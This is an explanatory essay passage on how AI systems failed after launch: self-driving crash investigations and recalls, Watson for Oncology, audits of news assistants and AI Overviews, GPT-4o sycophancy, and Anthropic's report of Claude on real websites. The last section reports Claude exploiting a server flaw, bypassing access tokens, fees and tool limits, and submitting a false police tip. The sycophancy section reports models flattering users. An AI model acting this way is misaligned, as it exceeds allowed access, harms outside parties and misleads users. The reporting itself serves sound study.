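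In October, DeepMind published a second post about the program, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), which discusses the weaknesses of self-play much more openly. It uses rock, paper, scissors to explain the main one. If the current version always plays rock, training produces a version that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each version beats the previous one 100–0, but the program never gets any better. That is a problem for Silver's proposed test, which took a series of 100–0 victories as a sign of steady progress. Silver is listed as a contributor to the post, and he made the prediction the following year.

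A standard remedy is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. An opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often cannot be exploited, because any fixed choice wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third. DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft. Some good strategies take longer to learn, and a program trained to win will drop them before it has learned to use them or defend against them.

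DeepMind therefore added exploiters to the league. While the main agents tried to beat everyone, the exploiters tried to expose the main agents' flaws, even if this made the exploiters poor players in general. The main agents had to learn to cope with these attacks. An exploiter resembles what Wang and colleagues later called an adversary, except that DeepMind used it during training instead of afterwards. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go follow the same principle, with one attacker at a time.

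The final version of AlphaStar played under limits on its camera view and speed that a professional player had approved. It played anonymously on StarCraft II's public online service and ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races.

This is strong evidence of skill against ordinary opponents, which the KataGo experiments do not measure. A trained adversary's 97% win rate is almost no guide to how often KataGo will fail in a normal game, and years of public use without a known ring attack suggest that such failures almost never happened. AlphaStar's anonymous opponents mostly had no chance to study it, so they were unlikely to find a weakness that needed preparation. Neither of DeepMind's posts reports an attack on the finished program by a newly trained exploiter, the test that KataGo's defences kept failing. MaNa, who had found a winning plan in January, praised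 the new version but added, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

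## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Investigators can't repeat a crash on a public road the way researchers can repeat KataGo's losses, so they have to work from the car's recordings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes. It does not assign legal blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and manufacturers report defects to it in recall filings. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update.

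These documents help show whether the causes Fletcher and colleagues identified for the 2007 contest collision recurred in cars on public roads.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered:

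| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
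| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. The car was still about 350 feet (107 metres) away 5.6 seconds before impact, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following its lane, and from its tracking history, meaning its previously recorded positions. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded this history and started again, usually assuming the object was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had her walking in front of the car.

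The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. This probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. According to the NTSB, the software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it did not do in Tempe. A better goal for pedestrians would not have helped with an object labelled as a bicycle.

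The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system did not alert her until the second was over. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision completely.

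Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little by itself, because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The maximum was 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum therefore took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car braking under both limits from that point would still have been doing more than 30 mph at impact, compared with about 17 mph if it had braked at the maximum immediately. Braking during the earlier seconds, which the software wasted on relabelling, would have reduced the impact speed much more than braking during the last one.

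The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British testing organization, Thatcham Research, also staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

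The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

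Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this with motorized dummies. The software failed to generalize to a situation that its design did not cover, but that situation was neither rare nor unknown to Uber. More trips would not have helped unless someone had used them to change the design.

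Uber changed its software after the crash. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation is good evidence that the changes together would have prevented this crash, though it can't show which one was decisive. The engineers also knew which case the software had to pass.

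### How closely Tempe resembles the 2007 collision

The closest parallel is the earlier test drive on which MIT's car, Talos, briefly lost track of another car and then treated it as a new arrival. Uber's software also treated a known object as new, though because the object's label had changed rather than because of sensor noise. The software's prediction step depended on labels staying the same. MIT's engineers had identified this design weakness in their own software about ten years before, though the particular bug was different.

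The two programs also made a similar mistake about movement. Talos treated Cornell's slow-moving car, Skynet, as static, and Uber's software treated the pedestrian as static whenever it had no history for her. Each then planned a path close to the supposedly static object. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to pass to the right of the pedestrian, the direction she was walking. Both teams had also accepted software that was less responsive to real danger in return for fewer false alarms, MIT through its speed threshold and Uber through its braking delay.

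The crashes are less alike in how hard it was to predict what others would do. Even with perfect detection, Talos could not have predicted that Skynet was about to start moving, whereas the pedestrian in Tempe was already walking across the road. Software that extrapolated her path from her recorded positions would probably have predicted the collision without inferring her intentions.

The cars had very different safeguards. DARPA had someone watching each robot from a chase car, whereas Uber relied on one person whom it barely supervised. Uber also switched off a working emergency brake. Neither the poor supervision nor the disabled brake has a counterpart in the 2007 findings.

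### Wrong predictions for unusual vehicles

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, Google's sister company, later ran driverless taxis. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving ahead and pulling the rear with it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed down. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, which calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

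This was almost the reverse of the error in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded an object's past too readily. Cruise's software gave an outdated prediction for the bus's hidden front section more weight than the slowing rear section directly ahead. A rule to always keep an object's history would have helped in Tempe but not in the Cruise crash.

A software release on 12 January introduced the fault, so the cars drove with it for ten weeks before the crash. Cruise reported no other collisions from it. This is consistent with the error being rare, since it occurred only if both sections of the bus were visible at first, the front section disappeared completely, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds.

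On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup's trailing wheels were turned and it kept travelling off to one side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly, and a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

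Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", which is believable. But the second crash illustrates how cars in a fleet that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might react differently to the same odd tow truck. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for up to 21 months before causing two collisions within minutes.

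The bus and pickup collisions are the clearest failures to generalize among the road cases. The cars had detected both vehicles, and the software went wrong only because those vehicles moved in unusual ways. Both companies left the field for the cause of the defect blank in their filings. They described when the predictions failed but did not say whether the software had learned from too few examples or followed a bad hand-written rule.

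The filings are equally brief about the repairs. Cruise updated its cars two days after the bus crash and said the problem would not recur. Two days may be enough to correct one sequence of events, but the filing contains no evidence about other long or jointed vehicles. KataGo's developers also fixed the weakness they knew about, and the program then lost to variations of the same attack.

### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

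On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The crash left her severely injured.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out.

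According to Exponent, a root cause of the dragging was that the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car therefore began pulling over to the edge of the road when it should have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, which should have been an acceptable place to stop, but Cruise's map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and kept the car moving.

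In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and judged the car more harshly. The car's sensors had tracked the woman in clear view for more than half a minute, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. The software stopped tracking her two seconds before the car reached her, and afterwards classified her only intermittently. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a system should not "forget" a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away.

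Cruise's car, like Uber's in Tempe, lost track of a person it had detected, but only Uber's did so because of its labels. Exponent concluded that the changing classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. A wrong estimate of where she was did contribute.

Exponent and Koopman differ most about the seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, but it started only 0.25 seconds before. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so avoiding her would have taken an instant reaction or some anticipation. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

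Koopman replies that the danger was visible earlier. The car had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman is persuasive that the car lacked caution, but it is less certain that more caution would have prevented this impact.

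After hitting the pedestrian, the car responded worse than an alert human driver would have. Exponent acknowledged that such a driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on. Cruise had remote staff who could have checked, but the car moved before they were connected. It eventually stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Without this fault detection, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

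According to Koopman, Exponent found no failed hardware or software. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but the designers had not made sure that the software could distinguish a minor bump from a person under the car. This was a failure to generalize to a rare case, while the mislabelled map was closer to an ordinary fault. Either problem alone might not have led to the dragging.

Most of the public argument was about what Cruise disclosed. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event and waited for questions, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of the meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and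 Society, noted that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The firm also did not interview the regulators. The report's criticism of Cruise is credible because it embarrassed the client, but its omissions call for more caution.

NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but closed it after Cruise recalled its software over how the cars behaved after a collision. The recall addressed the dragging of a pedestrian, but it could not settle whether the cars were careful enough before a collision.

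### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo issued a recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, and violations continued after Waymo's update. Recall filings normally end with the company's statement that it has fixed the problem, and it is unusual for regulators to test that statement, as they are now doing with Waymo.

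On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an online registry entry, reports the agency's finding that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also describes the inquiry as a test of the earlier recall.

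That finding shows that the update did not eliminate the problem. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after the repair lasted almost a year and the cars may have encountered far more school buses in that time. Checking this would require the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, before and after the update. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so unless the errors are confined to some unusual arrangement of bus, road and traffic, they show a weakness in a familiar situation.

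Waymo has also had repeated trouble with closed roads. It issued a recall in June after its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that these came days after the state barred the company's cars from freeways.

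The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said this because three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

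Sources differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 vehicles, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. The lower number may come from the June recall, which covered nearly 4,000.

In closed lanes and at intersections where police direct traffic, the permanent road layout remains but the usual rules no longer apply. A car has to recognize the exception from cones, signs or an officer's gestures. The 2007 contest cars had a related problem when they hurried into their lanes on a one-way road. In both settings, software continued a normally useful behaviour when there was no longer a reason for it. Waymo's public descriptions do not explain how its software reached the wrong decision, so the two problems may have had different causes.

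On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing in the middle of a block in a Santa Monica school zone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is preliminary, so the same caution applies. The pedestrian in Tempe was also crossing mid-block, but Uber's car failed there because it discarded her earlier positions and did not predict her path. Investigators would have to find similar faults in Waymo's data before anyone could attribute both crashes to the same cause.

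### Individual failures and crash rates

The number of vehicles in a recall can be much larger than the number of failures. Cruise's filing on the bus covered 300 driving systems after one collision, and Waymo's on the pickup covered 444 after two. Both companies reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because all of them ran the faulty software. Neither filing gives the miles driven, so a crash rate can't be calculated from either.

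Crash counts can also mislead. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents with the software driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, but a test car can contribute to such crashes by braking at odd moments. The records were also little help in predicting the Tempe crash, because in none of the 37 cases did the test car hit a pedestrian.

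A fair comparison with human drivers needs crashes per mile on similar roads and at the same level of severity. Severity matters because a robotaxi's sensors can record a scrape that a person would never report. The worst crashes are also so rare that comparing their rates takes a very large number of miles. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would still have a 61% chance of driving 50 million miles without one (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to provide strong evidence, at the usual 95% level, that it was safer than human drivers.

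Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so they allow an earlier comparison, but a fleet could have few of them and still have an unusual weakness in severe crashes. A low average also doesn't rule out shocking individual failures. A fleet that injured half as many people per mile as human drivers could still include cars that would keep driving with someone trapped underneath.

Agencies pick cases for their severity or for what they might reveal, so their investigations cannot show what share of all robotaxi crashes comes from failures to generalize. Crash rates also miss some failures. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing on school buses, and it also reported none involving the closed freeway lanes, so neither problem would have shown up in a count of crashes per mile.

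## Audits of medical, search, chat and agent products after launch

Evidence about AI products other than self-driving cars comes mostly from doctors, journalists and the companies themselves. A company that recalls a self-driving car has to tell a regulator what went wrong, but companies don't file recalls for wrong search results or flattering replies.

Errors in these products can have the same cause as an earlier failed demonstration, a different cause, or a similar weakness in another form. The match is never exact, because companies keep changing their systems. IBM's hospital version of Watson had the same name as the quiz program but different training data and a different task. Google changed the model behind its search answers between two rounds of the same outside test.

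### Watson for Oncology

After the quiz match, IBM applied Watson to cancer care in two projects. One was the Oncology Expert Advisor, developed with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center. ITPro's *Big Data news* (2017) reports that the system was meant to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so that clinicians could offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials. The university put the project on hold indefinitely as costs got out of control.

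The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project and skirted the University of Texas System's procurement rules. Those findings concern purchasing and don't show that the software gave bad advice, so the project's collapse is not evidence that the software failed to generalize.

The second project, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. It sorted a patient's possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". IBM engineers had trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

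In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer. According to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the slides, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division largely blamed the training, which used a small number of "synthetic" cases (invented patients) and relied on the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

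IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely. Fortune (2018) adds that no patients were harmed and that the complaints were two years old, which would date them to 2016, a year before the slides. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came up while IBM was testing the system and that no real patient received them. The hospital also said it had originally trained Watson on real patients' data and that IBM decided to switch to synthetic cases.

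If the hospital is right, the testing worked as intended. STAT's statement that customers had found some of the errors is harder to reconcile with the hospital's account, although customers can also test a program on invented patients. The slides establish that the program produced unsafe advice, but there is no published proof that the advice injured anyone.

Meanwhile, doctors in Asia had been comparing the program's choices with their own. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects some of the results. In Thailand, researchers compared choices for patients whom doctors had already treated and, separately, for new patients:

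| Cancer | India | Thailand, past patients | Thailand, new patients | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 96% | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| Breast | 93% | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Colon | 81% | 90% | 95% | – |
| Rectal | 93% | 94% | 76% | – |
| Stomach | – | 82% | 71% | – |
| Ovarian | – | 79% | 63% | – |
| Cervical | – | 56% | 78% | – |

Agreement on lung cancer was high everywhere, while agreement on breast cancer ranged from 70% to 93%. Local conditions explain some of the disagreement. An earlier, smaller Thai comparison found that differences often came from regional guidelines. In China, the main reason was economic constraints. A program that has learned one American hospital's preferences will sometimes recommend treatments that doctors elsewhere do not use or their patients cannot afford. IBM seems to have recognized this distribution shift, since its reply to STAT listed national guidelines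 for several cancers among the year's additions to the product.

Geography explains less of the variation within Thailand. Agreement was 22 percentage points higher for new patients than for past patients with cervical cancer, but 18 points lower for those with rectal cancer. Changes in Thai guidelines are unlikely to explain both differences, but small patient groups or software updates could.

Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found that Watson and doctors agreed on treatment for 91% of 250 patients in Shanghai, with a low of 72% for stage II rectal cancer. They disagreed about roughly 23 people. Choosing a slightly costlier drug and choosing a dangerous one count equally as disagreements. A handful of unsafe recommendations would hardly lower the rate, so the high agreement and STAT's findings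 can both be correct.

The definition of agreement was generous as well. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared under either "Recommended" or "For consideration". A program that lists several acceptable options is more likely to include the doctors' choice. IBM employees, who had an interest in the result, helped write *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), which compared the program with doctors at a Bangkok hospital.

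Watson's quiz-show error did not predict these problems in medicine, which had a different cause. Watson probably answered "Toronto" because it gave category titles a low weight. It had trained on many past clues from the same show it was tested on, with answers that anyone could check. Watson for Oncology had few training cases, some of them invented, and its "right answers" were the opinions of a few specialists. An engineer who understood the Toronto answer would still have had no reason to expect trouble with breast cancer in Thailand. The conditions that made the quiz program good were a more useful warning, because cancer care has no comparable archive of past questions with undisputed answers.

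### News answers from AI assistants

The largest audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and the broadcasters translated them into 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and "editorialization", meaning opinions the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting.

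Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall share would have been about 34%. Gemini's main problem was failing to link its claims to pages that supported them. It was not much worse than the others on accuracy, as all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of their answers. The test was more demanding on sourcing than ordinary use, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would add.

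The raters were also not neutral, because they worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants had used, and the EBU used the same report to call for more publisher control over such use. That could have made them stricter about borderline cases, but many of the errors were unambiguous. For example, in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

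The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the BBC used paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison does not show how much the models themselves improved. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

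When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as serious reporting. AI Overviews had made a similar mistake with the satirical article about eating rocks, and Google gave the misuse of satire as a cause of its search errors in 2024.

A shortage of serious pages, the other cause Google gave, does not fit the main pattern. Leaving sourcing aside, the questions that most often led to significant problems were whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war (48%) and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). News organizations had covered both stories heavily, so the assistants had plenty of serious pages to draw on, but these dated from different days and gave different figures. Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that the assistants often combined articles from different times into one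 misleading account. In the most extreme example, Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article.

The assistants also seldom declined to answer, refusing 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Watson, by contrast, did not answer ordinary quiz clues when its confidence was low. The EBU cites OpenAI research suggesting that language models guess because training and testing usually reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

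### Google's AI Overviews in two later tests

The EBU tested chat assistants, which are separate products from AI Overviews, the answers in Google's search results. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that The New York Times commissioned the AI startup Oumi to test AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. It ran one round in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and another in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

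Across 4,326 searches, AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of searches that produced a correct answer the user could confirm from the links therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

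Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is strong because OpenAI built the set from questions that at least one AI model had failed, so it is harder than a random sample of searches. An error rate on deliberately tricky questions can't support the estimate of 600 million inaccurate answers a day in the headline of TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*.

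Oumi also relied on its own AI model to check the answers, and Google can return different answers to the same search seconds apart. These problems affected both rounds, so the direction of change is more reliable than either percentage. The test is still a better guide to ordinary mistakes than the violation rate Google published in 2024.

The newer results only partly match Google's explanation of 2024, when it promised to limit the use of posts by ordinary users. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources. Inaccurate answers cited Facebook only slightly more often than accurate ones did (7% against 5%). The gap should be much larger if joke posts were still causing most of the errors. A Facebook page can also belong to a museum or a town council, so a citation to the site is weak evidence of whether a post was sincere.

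The unsupported answers are a newer problem. Google had written that AI Overviews show only information that top results back up. Top results did back up the rock answer, but they did not back up many of the 2026 answers, even correct ones. One possible reason is that a stronger model answers more often from what it learned in training and attaches links that only roughly fit. Google could check this by running the same questions with search switched off.

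Search errors after launch had a cause related to the one behind the failed demonstrations. Satire still misled a Google product in 2025, but the other measured errors had more to do with outdated pages, conflicting reports and links that did not support the text. In all of these, the system failed to identify which page could answer the question, or failed to stick to that page. Few of the errors came from a shortage of pages. The figures are already dated, because Gemini 3 was Google's most capable model only until May, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

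### Flattery after the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update returned ChatGPT's flattery to its earlier level but did not eliminate it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it included a sycophancy test in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, with lower scores being better. In a preliminary sample of real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

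So OpenAI had begun to measure what its launch tests had missed in April. The two results also agree, although OpenAI designed the test and chose what to count as sycophantic.

Outside researchers found sycophancy in other companies' models too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in October 2025, reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Human replies are an imperfect standard because strangers giving advice can be too harsh. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better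 and were more willing to use the model again.

This result supports OpenAI's explanation of its April failure more directly than anything in the company's post-mortem. If people prefer replies that flatter them, training on their approval will tend to produce flattery in any company's model. The result does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the April failure.

Plaintiffs have made more serious claims in court. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o's design encouraged psychological dependence, that it validated their son's most harmful thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and the filing of the lawsuit does not establish the cause.

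The teenager died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed. If sycophancy played any part, it came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, the kind of model OpenAI restored when it rolled back the update.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Microsoft had reported a similar problem with Bing two and a half years earlier, though long sessions had mainly affected Bing's tone. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, each share would be about 1.2 million people. These figures show how many vulnerable people rely on the product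 but do not measure harm from it, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for help.

The cause for chat products is best classified as related. OpenAI withdrew the faulty update within days, and its later measurements suggest real improvement. But the weakness behind the update remains, because people's approval is a poor guide to whether a reply is good for them. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much weight they give such approval when training newer models, so the evidence does not justify calling the cause the same.

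### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's shop trial involved one agent, a few suppliers and many colleagues who joked. By 2026, Anthropic's models were working on the open web. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that nobody had intended. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and around limits in its own page-fetching tool.

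Anthropic wrote that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and rated them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It left out the names of the organizations and many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to omit them, but it means outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account.

Philadelphia police independently confirmed one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

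Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", which it defined as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when a task cannot be completed as given. The same training could have produced both this and the shopkeeper's habit of giving discounts to almost anyone who asked, though the two failures look like opposites. An assistant that learns mainly from requests it should fulfil may learn too little about when to leave one unfulfilled. It would then tend to grant a customer's request at the expense of profit, and to keep pursuing a task after a website had refused it.

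This link is plausible, but Anthropic has not tested it, and the models also differed. One test would be to train two copies of a model, giving one of them many extra tasks in which the correct result is to stop and report a problem. If the extra training reduced both the discounts and the workarounds, a shared cause would be much more likely.

The test set-up was partly to blame, as it was in the shop. In the Philadelphia case, the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Submitting a made-up tip on a page with a tip form is close to what it was assigned to do. "Persistence" is a poor description of this, because the model does not seem to have met any obstacle. The wrong instruction is closer to an ordinary fault, although a more careful model would have recognized that police might act on the tip.

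*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access protects outside websites immediately but doesn't change the model's behaviour. Only the new training can do that, and its effect will be harder to measure if evaluations no longer resemble the open web. Copies of real websites would allow tests without the risk, provided the model treats them like the originals.

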